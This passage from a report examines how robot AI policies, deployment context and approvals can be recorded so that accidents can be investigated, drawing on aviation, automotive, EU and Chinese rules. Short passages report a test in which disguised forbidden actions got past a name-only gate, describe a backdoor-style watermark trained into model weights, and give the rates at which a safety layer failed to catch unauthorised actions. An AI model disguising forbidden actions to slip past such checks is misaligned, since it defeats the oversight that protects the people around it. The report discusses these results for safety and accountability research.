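| Cloud and on-device variants under one name | Same | Differs | Differs | May differ |
| Provider silently replaces the model | Same | Changes, but the customer cannot calculate it | Changes, but the customer cannot calculate it | May change, and the customer can run the test |
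| Robot learns in the field | Same | Out of date after the next change to the weights | Out of date after the next change to any item | Out of date once behaviour changes |

Calibration is the easiest of these cases to get wrong, because technicians often recalibrate a robot after a collision. If they overwrite the old values, nobody can reproduce the policy's inputs or work out where the robot's foot was actually going. The robot should save the old values before it accepts new ones.

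Google DeepMind offers its Gemini Robotics models both from the cloud and in a version that runs on the robot. Qin and colleagues cite this as an example of nominally the same model existing in different forms. A robot could use a cloud model while connected and a smaller local one when the connection drops. A single version entry for the day would then be wrong for part of that day, so the robot should record a model identifier with each chunk of actions.

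When a policy runs on a provider's servers, the provider can replace it without the robot's owner noticing. Qin and colleagues know of no documented robotics incident of this kind, but they point out that providers already retire and replace the models they serve on their own schedules. A customer could require the provider to return a signed configuration hash with each response and to archive the matching files. The signature would prove what the provider reported, even if the report was false, so the provider could not change its account after an accident.

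The running policy is hardest to identify when a robot learns in the field, partly because its behavior may change while its weights stay the same. Qin and colleagues describe ASPIRE, an NVIDIA system that writes new robot skills as code and keeps those that pass testing. It raised the success rate on unfamiliar long tasks from 4% to 31% with no human involved. Adding such a skill would not change a hash of the weights, so the configuration list has to include the skill library and any memories the robot consults when it acts.

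Archiving weights also takes much more storage than estimated earlier if each robot learns separately in the field, because that estimate assumed the whole fleet shared one copy. A robot that saved a new 6-gigabyte model every night would fill about 2.2 terabytes a year, and 1,000 such robots would fill 2.2 petabytes. If the nightly learning changed only a small add-on with 1% as many numbers, each robot would need about 22 gigabytes a year. A developer who wants robots to learn separately therefore has a good reason to confine the learning to a small part of the model.

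### Identity without the weights

Qin and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from these cases. They argue that if a robot's weights, skills and even its body can change, none of these can establish whether it is still the robot that somebody authorised. They propose attaching its identity to a signed statement of authority, called a boundary contract. The contract sets out what the robot is for, what it may not do, which capabilities it has, which bodies it may use and who may update it. A hash of the contract serves as the robot's public identity.

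The robot can learn freely within the contract, with each change recorded in a signed log and the identity hash staying the same. Anything that would widen the contract, such as a new power, body or model supplier, needs the operator's signature and produces a new hash. A gate between the policy and the robot enforces the contract by checking the effect of every proposed action. In a software test with 32 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, a gate that checked only the action's name let through 75%, while one that traced the action's effect let through none.

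The proposal deals well with permission. It would give an investigator a precise statement, signed before the accident, of what the robot was allowed to do, and it would prevent a robot from quietly acquiring new powers by learning a skill. It is much less clear whether the gate would work for physical movement. The tested gate tracked effects such as reading or changing data, which software can observe directly, but the effect of a kick depends on whether a child is in the way. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved how to check the effects of open-ended actions reliably.

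However, the contract does not identify the policy. Suppose a show robot learns on Monday night to lean further forward during a spin kick, and on Tuesday it hits a spectator. The change breaks no rule in the contract, so the identity hash is the same on both days. The investigator can use the hash to identify which permissions applied, but has to run the weights from before and after Monday's learning to find out whether it caused the accident. The signed log would help by showing that learning took place, but the investigator would still need both sets of weights.

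According to Qin and colleagues, regulators and insurers will ask after an accident, "which committed individual, under which authority, did this?" An investigator also has to ask which software produced the movement, so an incident record should hold both hashes.

Qin and colleagues have a stake in the proposal because they built AEROS, the research system they present as a working example. They ask readers to weigh the example with that in mind, although their formal declaration lists no competing interests. The gate test also comes from their own companion report. They say they know of no demonstration that follows one robot through its whole working life under such a scheme.

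### What a watermark can prove afterwards

If nobody recorded the version, an investigator might hope to recover it from a watermark, a hidden mark that a developer puts in a policy to prove ownership. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, hide one in the random noise from which a policy generates its actions. The owner's software mixes ordinary noise, z, with noise generated from a secret key, r:

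z′ = √(1 − β²) · z + β · r

β sets the strength of the mark. The two kinds of noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, so the mixture's variance is (1 − β²) + β² = 1. To anyone without the key, the mixture looks like ordinary noise. To check a suspect robot, the owner records its motor commands, searches for the noise that would have produced them, and compares that noise with the key.

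Liu and colleagues tested two policies on two sets of simulated tasks. Given 16 runs of a policy, the method detected the mark every time in all four combinations of policy and task set, at a threshold that would wrongly flag 1% of unmarked policies. An owner who gives each release or customer a different key can also tell which key a robot's policy carries. But an accident supplies only one run. Heavy smoothing or jitter in the commands also cut detection below 20% in one combination, and robots often smooth commands for ordinary reasons.

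In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the mark in the weights instead, by training the policy on images that contain a hidden message. To check for the mark, a tester replaces two of the model's internal parts with detection parts, which output the probability that the model descends from the protected one. The tester needs access to the model's internals, but the robot does not have to move.

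Both methods try to keep the watermark detectable after someone fine-tunes the model. This helps an owner find stolen copies, but an investigator needs a mark that fine-tuning would change, because the fine-tuning may have caused the accident. A watermark can show that a policy came from a particular developer, and perhaps from a particular release if each has its own key. It cannot show that the weights are exactly the ones in the archive, or which calibration and safety limits were in use. A test after the accident also identifies only the policy running at the time of the test. In principle, an owner could apply Liu and colleagues' method to the commands recorded during the accident, but only if the robot had also kept its camera images and the identifier for that run. A robot that keeps all of these could easily keep a configuration hash too.

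A missing watermark is even weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues found that their hidden watermark does not transfer to a new policy trained to imitate the marked one. A failed test could mean that the policy came from somewhere else, that it was trained to imitate the marked policy, or that smoothing hid the watermark.

### Configuration records in aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers already keep a list much like the one a configuration hash is computed from. Aviation authorities accept DO-178C, an industry standard published in 2011, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for use. It calls for a software configuration index, which identifies the program the aircraft runs, its source code and the instructions for building the program from that code. The index can also include integrity checks on the finished program. A companion index identifies the compilers and other tools, because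 a different compiler can turn the same source code into a different program.

DO-178C also covers data files that change how a program behaves without changing the program itself. It calls these parameter data items and treats each as something to identify and control separately. A policy's weights fit this description well. An equivalent index for a robot would list the weights, the training code and data that produced them, and the software that runs them. The index describes an approved product, though, not what was installed on a particular aircraft on a particular day. An investigator needs the airline's maintenance records for that, and each robot likewise needs its own record of what was loaded and when.

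Under UN Regulation 156, on software updates in vehicles, the manufacturer assigns an identification number to the software that matters for each type of safety approval. The number for automated lane keeping, which Regulation 157 covers, is the R157 number. The number must be readable through a standard port on the car, or the manufacturer must declare the software versions instead. For each number, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions before and after every update, with data for checking that the files are intact.

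The number changes only when an update requires a new or extended approval. A manufacturer can fix a small fault, judge that the approval is unaffected and leave the number unchanged, so two cars with the same number may be running different software. An investigator who reads only the number could miss the difference and would have to consult the register to find it. A small change to a prompt can alter a robot's movement, so the incident record should give the configuration hash directly.

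### What EU machinery law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to van der Zwaan (2026), an executive at the software company Solid Sands. It is the closest the law comes to a general duty to record robot software, although it does not cover cars, aircraft or equipment made specifically for amusement parks. Its safety requirements contain four relevant duties.

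| What the machine must do | For how long |
|---|---|
| Identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, in an easily accessible form | At all times |
| Collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate intervention in its software, or any change to the software or its configuration | No period stated |
| Keep a tracing log of data about interventions, and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine went on the market or into service | Five years after the upload |
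| If its behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" and it can operate with varying autonomy, record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems | One year after collection |

The five-year retention period runs from the upload rather than the accident. If a technician uploads safety software in March 2027 and the robot is still using it when it hurts somebody in April 2032, the log of that upload may no longer exist. The log also omits the version the robot arrived with. The duty to identify the current software would fill that gap if someone reads the version before the next update.

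These duties cover the learned policy only if it performs a safety function, which the Regulation defines as one that serves a measure to eliminate or reduce a risk (a "protective measure"). When a policy decides how to lift a box or perform a kick, only the shield that checks its output performs a safety function. The one-year duty would therefore apply to the shield's decisions and not to the policy's, and the five-year duty to log versions would apply to the shield's software.

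The policy might still come within the rules in two ways. First, if the manufacturer relies on the policy itself to slow the robot near people, the policy performs a safety function. Second, the duty to collect evidence of changes covers the machine's software and configuration in general, so it should apply to a replacement policy even if the policy has no protective role. But that duty has no retention period of its own, and evidence that somebody changed the policy need not identify the old or new version.

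A manufacturer could also argue that a policy with fixed weights is not "self-evolving", since it stops learning before the sale. The term is not among the 38 that the Regulation defines. If the argument succeeded, a robot with fixed weights throughout would be exempt from the one-year duty. Separating the shield from the policy is good engineering, but it also exempts the policy from the strictest recording duty, which creates an awkward incentive. The Regulation should require a record of the policy's proposals as well as the shield's decisions.

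The two retention periods also exist "exclusively" to let a manufacturer prove compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so they give an injured person no right to see the data.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that simplifies the EU's AI rules, also amends the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP explains that it moves machinery to a part of the EU's AI Act where that Act's technical obligations do not apply directly. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will in future appear only in the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add them, according to an opinion article, Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, which objects that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations in the meantime. That objection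 is fair for subjects such as data governance and bias, but the Regulation does address systems that learn, through its one-year recording duty. The Commission could close the gap for policies by extending that duty to any learned model that moves the machine.

### Replaying the policy

Investigators need the exact version mainly to replay it on the sensor data from before the accident and compare the movements it produces with the ones the robot made. A replay requires several things besides the version.

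- **Observations.** The policy needs the camera images, joint readings and instructions that it received, in the same order and with the same delays. Compressed video may not be good enough, because compression alters the images. This is a reason to keep the original frames from around an event, as in the 129-megabyte estimate for 14 seconds.
- **Internal state.** Some policies carry over a memory or an unfinished chunk of actions from one moment to the next. Starting them afresh can produce a different movement.
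- **Random seed.** A policy that generates actions from noise needs the same noise. For a chunk of 100 actions with 32 numbers each, like those in HAF-VLA, the noise would take up 12.8 kilobytes. The robot can instead save the seed, a short number from which its software generates all the noise, along with a count of how much it has used.
- **Sampling settings.** These include how many steps the policy takes to refine the noise and how much of each chunk the robot carries out before looking again.
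- **Hardware and libraries.** The investigator should use the same type of chip and the same versions of the supporting software.

The replayed and recorded actions also have to come from the same stage of processing. Liu and colleagues describe a model that outputs 32 numbers at each step, of which a single-arm robot uses seven. The robot's software may then clip, smooth or delay those seven. If an investigator compares the policy's raw output with the final motor commands, even a perfect replay will appear not to match.

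Even with all of this, the replay may not match exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics chips do many additions at once, and the order in which they combine the results may vary with the chip or with the number of requests a cloud server is handling. The differences are usually far too small to see in a robot's movement, but occasionally a policy is almost evenly balanced between two actions, and a tiny difference can change which one it selects.

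If the seed is missing, the investigator can still run the policy many times with different noise. If 30 of 1,000 runs produce the kick, the policy could have caused it, but this doesn't prove that it did. If none of the 1,000 runs produces it, the investigator can be 95% confident that the policy's chance of kicking in that situation was below about 0.3%, and should examine the other layers and the person with the handset more closely.

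An investigator may also want to know whether the previous version of the policy would have avoided the accident. Running the old version on the recorded images shows what it would have done only until it first moves differently. After that, the robot's camera would have been somewhere else and the people around it might have reacted differently, so the recorded images no longer apply. Predicting what would have happened next requires simulating the robot, the floor and everyone within reach, and the prediction can be only as accurate as the record of those conditions.

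## Where and under what conditions the policy acted

To reconstruct an accident, an investigator also needs the deployment context: the robot body, site, task, operating mode and surrounding conditions. A configuration hash covers very little of this. One robot could be carrying towels along an empty corridor while another with the same hash carries boiling water through a crowded kitchen.

### Two meanings of "where"

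An accident happens at a physical site, but the decision that caused it may have been made elsewhere. A policy can run on a computer inside the robot or in a data centre hundreds of kilometres away, and a remote agent in Michigan can answer a question from a driverless car in another state. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, notes that a cloud or model provider may shape what a robot can do while the safety effects appear at the site. His main concern is jobs and market power, but this separation also matters after an accident. An investigator can measure the floor and find witnesses at the site, but where the decision was made determines which company holds the logs and whose clock timestamped them.

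The record should give a separate location for each layer of control, and the time of any change, because different layers can run in different places. Suppose a planner in a data centre tells a hospital robot to take a tray to bed 4, a policy on the robot chooses the path, and a safety controller in its base limits the speed. If the tray hits a visitor, the mistake could have come from any of the three.

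Distance to the server can also add delay. If a cloud policy takes half a second to respond, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second will have moved 70 centimetres since the robot captured the image it is acting on. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, they will have moved 7 centimetres. A log entry of only "connected" would be the same in both cases, so the robot should record the measured delay.

### The facts to record

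| Fact | What to write down | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Robot identity and body | Serial number, model, replaced limbs or sensors | Which machine was it, and could its body have made this movement? |
| Gripper or tool | Type, serial number, date fitted | What touched the person, and had anyone tested the policy with it? |
| Payload | Object, weight, how the robot held it | Did the load make the robot harder to stop or easier to tip over? |
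| Site and zone | Building, floor, room, position, map version | Was the robot somewhere it had permission to be? |
| Task instruction | Exact words or command, sender, time | Was the robot doing what somebody had asked? |
| Operating mode | Autonomous, assisted, teleoperated, test or maintenance, with times of changes | How much of the movement came from the policy? |
| People nearby | Number and distance, and whether they were staff, patients, visitors or children | Who was at risk, and had the robot detected them? |
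| Network condition | Delay, lost messages, disconnections | Was the robot using old information or cut off from help? |
| Active safety limits | Speed, force and distance limits in effect at that moment | Did the robot break a limit, or was the limit too loose? |

These facts change at different rates. A robot keeps its serial number for life, but its tools may change several times a day, and the people around it move every second. A form that staff fill in at the start of a shift would probably give the correct serial number but be useless for showing where people were. The robot should log the slow-changing facts whenever they change and record the fast-changing ones in the action trace.

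The entry for people nearby needs to include both what the robot detected and what other evidence shows. If the robot's log lists no one within two metres but a security video shows a child one metre away, that discrepancy is probably the most important fact in the record. The number of people and their distances from the robot are enough for most purposes, so the robot need not store names.

Investigators can easily misread a safety limit if the record doesn't give the exact value in effect. Suppose a robot may travel at 1 metre a second in an empty corridor but only 0.3 near people, and it hits someone at 0.8. If the lower limit was active, the speed controller failed. If the higher limit was active, the controller worked correctly, and the investigator should find out why the robot had not switched to the lower one.

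### Approved and actual conditions

The table describes the actual context. An investigator also needs the approved context, meaning the conditions in which someone had decided the robot could work. In automated driving, the operational design domain defines these conditions, which might include certain roads, speeds and weather.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey published in July 2026, argues that robots need a broader version because they also handle objects, use tools and touch things. This version would specify the permitted robot configuration, tools, payloads, types of object, workspace, kinds of contact, distance from people, communication conditions, tasks and supervision. The survey rightly calls "indoor operation" too vague, since the term covers both an empty storeroom and a children's ward.

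Investigators need both the approved context and the actual context so that they can compare them. The actual context might show that a robot was moving at 0.8 metres a second with two visitors a metre away, but the approved context is needed to show whether anyone had judged that to be safe. If the robot was within its approved conditions, either those conditions allowed something dangerous or some part of the system failed. If it was outside them, the investigator has to find out how it got there and whether anything should have stopped it. Sometimes the approval doesn't mention the condition that mattered, such as the presence of children. In that case nobody can say whether the robot was within its approved conditions, and whoever writes the record should note the omission instead of guessing.

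A robot can check some of these conditions itself. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate software layer that applies different rules in different environments, because an action that is acceptable in simulation may need a person's approval in a shared room. An incident record for such a robot should identify which rules were active. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions but detected only 61.3% of problems that arose during an action. A robot's own report that it stayed within its limits is therefore weak evidence, so the record should include the measurements behind it.

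### Graded trustworthiness

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* bases its whole framework on stated conditions. A claim that a robot is fit for use applies to one combination of system version, task, body, environment, authority and evidence. If any of these changes, the claim may no longer hold, even if the robot still seems to work perfectly.

The evidence includes tests of whether the robot succeeds safely. The survey defines a safe-success rate (SSR):

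SSR = number of trials completed without an unacceptable violation ÷ number of trials

If a robot completes 96 of 100 deliveries but hits somebody during six of those 96, its success rate is 96% and its safe-success rate is 90%. Both rates apply only to the conditions of the test. Even a rate of 100% in an empty corridor would provide little evidence about how the robot would perform in a corridor full of visitors.

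The survey grades the strength of these claims on a six-level scale.

| Level | What the evidence and safeguards support |
|---|---|
| T0 | No established claim, as with a selective demonstration |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within physical limits, under continuous human supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and a person ready to take over |
| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions, with the robot able to recognise when it should stop or ask for help |
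| T4 | Several tasks in a validated domain, with the robot able to handle foreseeable failures without immediate human help |
| T5 | A claim that a controlled process keeps valid as tasks, models and conditions change |

A level applies to the combination, not to the robot, so the same robot might be at T3 when it carries linen at night and T1 when it hands cups to patients. The weakest safety-critical part of the case sets the maximum level, so a very capable model doesn't raise the level if monitoring is poor. The level can fall when evidence expires, monitoring stops working or the configuration changes.

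The survey offers the scale for analysis, not certification, and leaves numerical thresholds to future standards, so two assessors could reasonably give the same deployment different levels. It is useful for an incident record to include "T3" with its date, but the investigator also needs the six facts on which that level is based.

The survey's advice on logging is less complete than its advice on approval. It recommends recording versions, hardware configuration, the active task, relevant observations, proposed and executed actions, authorisation decisions, interventions, timing and outcome. A company might decide that "relevant observations" do not include the workspace, the people nearby or the state of the network. The survey recommends that an approval limit all of these, so its list for the log should name them too.

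### A gripper changed after validation

The survey notes that earlier validation may no longer support a deployment after a change such as a new gripper. Suppose engineers test a hospital robot with soft fingers and limit its grip to 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms. The fingers press on 4 square centimetres. A technician later fits narrow metal fingers for lifting thin trays, and these press on only half a square centimetre. The robot then traps a nurse's hand.

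The safety controller may have worked as intended, because the force never exceeded 100 newtons. But the contact area was smaller, so the pressure rose from 25 to 200 newtons per square centimetre. If the technician changed no settings, the configuration hash is also the same as during validation. An investigator who had only the software version and the force log would find nothing wrong.

The gripper entry shows that the technician had fitted metal fingers, and the validation report shows that the engineers had tested a different gripper. These records do not prove that the metal fingers caused the injury. The investigator could repeat the grasp on an instrumented artificial hand with each gripper. If the soft fingers also produced harmful pressure, the original limit was too high and the technician's change would not fully explain the injury.

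A technician could easily forget to record by hand which tool is attached to the robot. It would be more reliable to give the gripper an electronic serial number that the robot reads each time it starts work. For simpler tools, the robot could save a photo of the attached tool.

### A robot moved to another ward

Suppose the hospital keeps the soft fingers but moves the robot from an orthopaedic ward to a dementia ward. The version, body, tool, task and street address stay the same. But a patient with dementia may hold on to the robot, or stand in front of it without responding to its warning. The new ward may also have narrower doors and weaker Wi-Fi.

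The robot's recorded position may also be misleading. Indoor robots often record their position relative to a map, so "12.4 metres east, 3.1 metres north" is a different place on each ward's map. The record therefore needs the map's name and version as well as the coordinates. If staff loaded the wrong map, the coordinates could place the robot in an empty storeroom when it was beside a bed.

The wording of the site approval determines whether the hospital had permission to move the robot, but not whether the earlier evidence still applies. The survey recommends analysing the effect of each safety-relevant change, with targeted tests for minor changes and perhaps a new evaluation when people face different hazards. The hospital could probably keep its test results for how the robot lifts a tray, but should repeat tests that depend on how patients behave. An investigator would want to see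 the analysis of the move, or learn that nobody had done one.

### The US crash report form

American regulators already collect some of these facts for automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads. The requirement applies if an automated driving system, or a driver assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. It therefore includes crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. Robot records also need to cover the period before contact, because a log that shows "manual" at the moment of contact may omit an autonomous movement that began two seconds earlier.

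Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, strikes a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. The pedestrian rule is a better model for robots than the jolt that triggers a car's event data recorder, because it covers collisions that cause only a small injury.

California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* (2025), which refers companies to NHTSA's definitions of the fields, gives a readable list of what a report contains.

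| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Identification or serial number, make, model, model year |
| Control | Type of driver or operator, automation feature version, whether a system was engaged, operating entity |
| Time and place | Date, time, coordinates, address, type of road |
| Conditions | Road surface, weather, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain |
| Collision | What the vehicle hit, worst alleged injury, movements before the crash, speed, points of contact, airbags, towing, seat belts |
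| Evidence | Sources of the report, available data such as video or telematics, investigating agency |
| Account | A written narrative |

NHTSA describes the version field as the name of the automation version, "such as a trade name or other designator", so a company could apparently enter just a release name. The previous form, which NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines, had separate fields for the system, hardware and software versions and included a question about state or local permits. California's template has no separate software version or permit field.

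NHTSA shortened the form to reduce work for companies. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates the annual burden at 19,208 hours, down from 31,319, though part of the reduction comes from fewer duplicate reports and other changes. Because NHTSA can still ask a company for more information during an investigation, a short form is a defensible way to decide which crashes to look into. But entering a software version takes seconds, and without it NHTSA cannot easily tell whether ten similar crashes involved the same release.

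To answer the question about the operational design domain, the company also has to draw a conclusion. The reader can't tell from a "yes" which conditions the company had approved. If the company has published its limits, the reader can partly check the answer against the time, weather and road fields. A robot incident form should record both the approved and the actual conditions so that the investigator can compare them.

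Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. If a company claims either of the first two, a redaction notice replaces the entire entry in the public file. In the narrative, the company must mark the specific words it wants to hide. NHTSA receives the full text and can reject a claim. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency itself removes the last six characters of the vehicle identification number and the day of the month to protect privacy.

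Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) supports continued reporting but objects to these redactions. The group accepts that some technical details deserve protection as trade secrets, but argues that accounts of crashes help researchers understand how crashes happen. It objects especially strongly to redacting the operational design domain. A yes or no about one crash would show the public whether the car was somewhere it was designed to be, while revealing little about how the company's software works.

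The public data also leave out how much each fleet drives, because companies don't have to report it. Four collisions in 2,000 hours would be far more worrying than four in 200,000. Liu's proposed minimum report for robots includes operating hours, along with the model version, provider, integrator, site and types of task. He designed it for regular reports on deployment and employment, so it lacks the second-by-second facts that an accident investigator needs, but it would show how common a deployment was, which can't be learned from the record of a single accident.

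### China's identity codes for humanoids

In May 2026 China launched a national scheme to identify individual humanoid robots. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports in *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) that every humanoid must have a 29-digit identity code. The standardisation body of China's industry ministry leads the platform behind the scheme. Jiang writes in *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID* that the scheme covers humanoids made in China.

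A humanoid robot on China's lifecycle management platform receives its ID code when it leaves the factory (TechNode, *China launches first humanoid robot lifecycle management platform in Beijing*, 2026). The platform covers research, manufacturing, market approval, sales, maintenance, decommissioning and recycling (Beijing Municipal Government, *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*, 2026). The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that over 28,000 robots across 200 models are enrolled, and that the system logs joint wear, battery status and the history of the AI's training.

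It is unclear whether the platform records policy versions. The code almost certainly doesn't. According to *China assigns humanoid robot digital IDs for safety tracking*, an article on the trade site Humanoid Guide, the code has two digits for tracking across borders, four for the manufacturer, six for the product and 17 for the individual robot, which leaves none of its 29 digits for software. The training history that The Next Web mentions might include versions, but a history of how a developer trained a model is different from the log an investigator needs, which records when a particular robot started and stopped using that model.

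The code could still identify the machine involved. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) describes members of the public scanning a robot with a phone to see its manufacturer, model and production date. The Beijing government's account, published about a week later, says dedicated "ID cards" are still to come, so scanning may not yet work for most robots.

The robot in Urumqi kicked the boy days after the scheme's launch. If it had carried a code that a bystander could scan, the AI Incident Database might have been able to identify its model with certainty instead of calling it "likely" a G1. But the code would stay the same when the robot's software, tool or site changed, so an investigator would still have to ask the park what software the robot was running and what it had been told to do that day.

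## Approvals given before the robot operates

A standing approval is permission given before a robot operates, such as permission to release a policy or use it at a site. An investigator may have to look for four kinds of standing approval, because each covers something different and they usually come from different people.

| Approval | Who usually gives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Product certification | The manufacturer, sometimes with an independent body | The design of the machine |
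| Release | The policy's developer | One version of the policy on one type of robot |
| Commissioning | The site's owner or the firm that installs the robot | This robot in this place, after checks there |
| Task permission | A manager at the site | A class of tasks, such as carrying linen |

Suppose a hospital robot spills hot soup on a patient. The robot may have a valid certificate, a properly released policy and a commissioning report for the ward, but the ward manager had allowed it to carry only linen. Or the manager may have allowed soup, but an engineer had loaded an unreleased test version of the policy that morning. The robot might instead have been commissioned only for another ward and then moved, or an installer might have altered it so much that its certificate no longer applied. In each case three approvals are valid and one is missing, so an investigator who asked only whether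 the robot was "approved" could get a truthful yes from three people out of four.

A robot can carry a CE mark without an outsider having examined it. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer draws up a declaration of conformity and so takes responsibility for the machine's compliance. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, manufacturers can assess most products themselves, and an independent body must take part only for six categories of high-risk machinery. The incident record should therefore name whoever did the assessment.

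### What a signer has to record

After working on an aircraft, US mechanics must make an entry in its maintenance record. The federal rule, *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records* (eCFR), requires the entry to describe the work, give the date it was completed, and name the person who did it if someone else approves it. The approver adds a signature, certificate number and kind of certificate. Airlines with their own approved maintenance programmes keep records under separate rules.

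A mechanic's signature approves an aircraft's return to service "only for the work performed", so a mechanic who signs for a new tyre has not approved the engine. Likewise, an engineer who signs for a new arm controller should not appear to have approved the policy that sends it commands.

The certificate number lets an investigator check that the signer had the authority to approve the work, which is separate from the authority to do it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration* (2024) has one section on who may do maintenance and another on who may approve an aircraft's return to service. Similarly, a technician may be skilled at installing a robot's policy but have no authority to release it for operation.

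The aviation entry needs only a date, however. If a technician replaces a policy on the day of an accident, the date won't show whether the replacement came before the accident. The US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, are stricter. eCFR's *Signature manifestations* requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The meaning matters when one person signs a test report as its author and another signs it to approve a release based on the report. Without the meaning, the author could appear to have authorised the robot.

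Part 11 also requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can copy the signature onto another record by ordinary means (Code of Federal Regulations (2024)). A robot's approver could meet this requirement by cryptographically signing the configuration hash, because a signature for one version would fail a check against any other.

Neither rule requires an approval to state when it expires or the conditions in which it holds. A robot approval needs these limits because the person giving it, unlike a mechanic signing for finished work, is also predicting how a policy will behave in situations nobody has tested.

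### The fields of an approval

Together, these rules and the comparison between approved and actual conditions give the fields that a robot's approval record needs.

| Field | Example | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Full name, with date and time of signing | Who decided, and whether they did so before the accident |
| Role | Equipment manager, signing as "approval" and not "review" | Whether this person made the decision or only checked a document |
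| Source of power | Delegation letter from the hospital director | Whether this person was entitled to decide |
| Exact version | Configuration hash and release name | Whether the approval covers the software that was running |
| Scope | One serial number, the orthopaedic ward, linen and closed containers | Whether it covers this robot, place and task |
| Conditions | Soft fingers fitted, at most 0.3 metres a second near people | Whether the robot stayed within what the approver had accepted |
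| Evidence relied on | Hashes of the validation report and ward test, with known gaps | What the approver could have known |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or any change of gripper | Whether the approval had lapsed |
| Revocation | Who withdrew it, why, when, and when the robot received the withdrawal | Whether somebody had already told the robot to stop |

An approval covers a movement at time t only if

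t_signed ≤ t < min(t_expiry, t_revoked) and C_running = C_approved,

where C is the configuration hash, and if the task, place and conditions at time t were all within the approval. The approver must also have had the power to give it at the time of signing. The investigator has to run this check separately for the release, the commissioning and the task permission, and to compare the certificate with the machine as it stood.

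An incident record should include both the time an approval was withdrawn and the time the robot received the withdrawal, because the withdrawal can arrive late. Suppose a manager withdraws permission at 10:00, the robot's Wi-Fi is down until 10:20, and the robot hits somebody at 10:10. The approval had already ended, but the robot was still working under it. A record with only the 10:00 entry could suggest that the robot kept running after receiving the withdrawal, while one with only the 10:20 entry could suggest that the manager withdrew permission after the collision.

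An approver who sets no expiry date should write "none". An empty field could mean that the approval was permanent or that nobody had considered whether it should expire.

### From recorded attempt to release

The evidence behind a policy's release can be hard to reconstruct because a developer may retrain the policy many times on changing data. *RoboLineage* (2026), a paper from TranscEngram, the University of Hong Kong and the Beijing Institute of Technology, presents an open-source system that uses AI agents for much of the work and records each step between a robot's practice attempts and the decision to release a policy.

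1. **Rollout.** The robot attempts a task, and the system stores the camera images, joint data, actions and operator's interventions, with hashes.
2. **Review.** One agent labels selected moments during the attempt. Another examines the evidence afterwards and writes down whether the attempt succeeded, where it failed and how confident the review is.
3. **Admission.** A further agent applies fixed rules to send the attempt to the training set, a human reviewer, a pool of useful failures or the reject pile. If an operator changes the decision, the record shows who did so, which field they changed and what evidence they cited.
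4. **Dataset lock.** Before training starts, the system freezes the list of accepted attempts and the hashes of their records.
5. **Checkpoint.** Training produces a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights. The system stores its hash with the hash of the dataset lock, the parent policy and the version of the training code.
6. **Evaluation.** The new policy goes through trials, and an agent summarises successes, safety problems and anything it does worse than its parent.
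7. **Deployment ticket.** An agent recommends that the team deploy the policy, hold it, return to an earlier one or collect more data.

An investigator can follow this chain backwards. If a robot drops a tray because it grips too near the edge, the investigator can use the checkpoint's hash to find the dataset lock, and the lock to find every attempt used in training. Those attempts show whether someone admitted bad grasps to the training set or whether it had few examples of that kind of tray. The extra records average 68 kibibytes per attempt, compared with 72.6 mebibytes of raw data.

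The ticket comes closest to a release approval. *RoboLineage* gives it these fields:

| Ticket field | Use in an approval record |
|---|---|
| Recommendation and confidence | Show what the software advised, but not what anyone decided |
| Supporting evidence and threshold checks | Provide the evidence relied on |
| Blocking risks | Give reasons against release that the approver could have read |
| Coverage caveats | Identify situations with too little data, which could become conditions |
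| Policy hash | Gives the exact version, if it covers the whole configuration |
| Required approvals and approval state | Show which approvals the release needs and whether it has them |
| Rollback target | Names the version to return to |
| Next-collection hints | Guide further training, so they add little to an approval |

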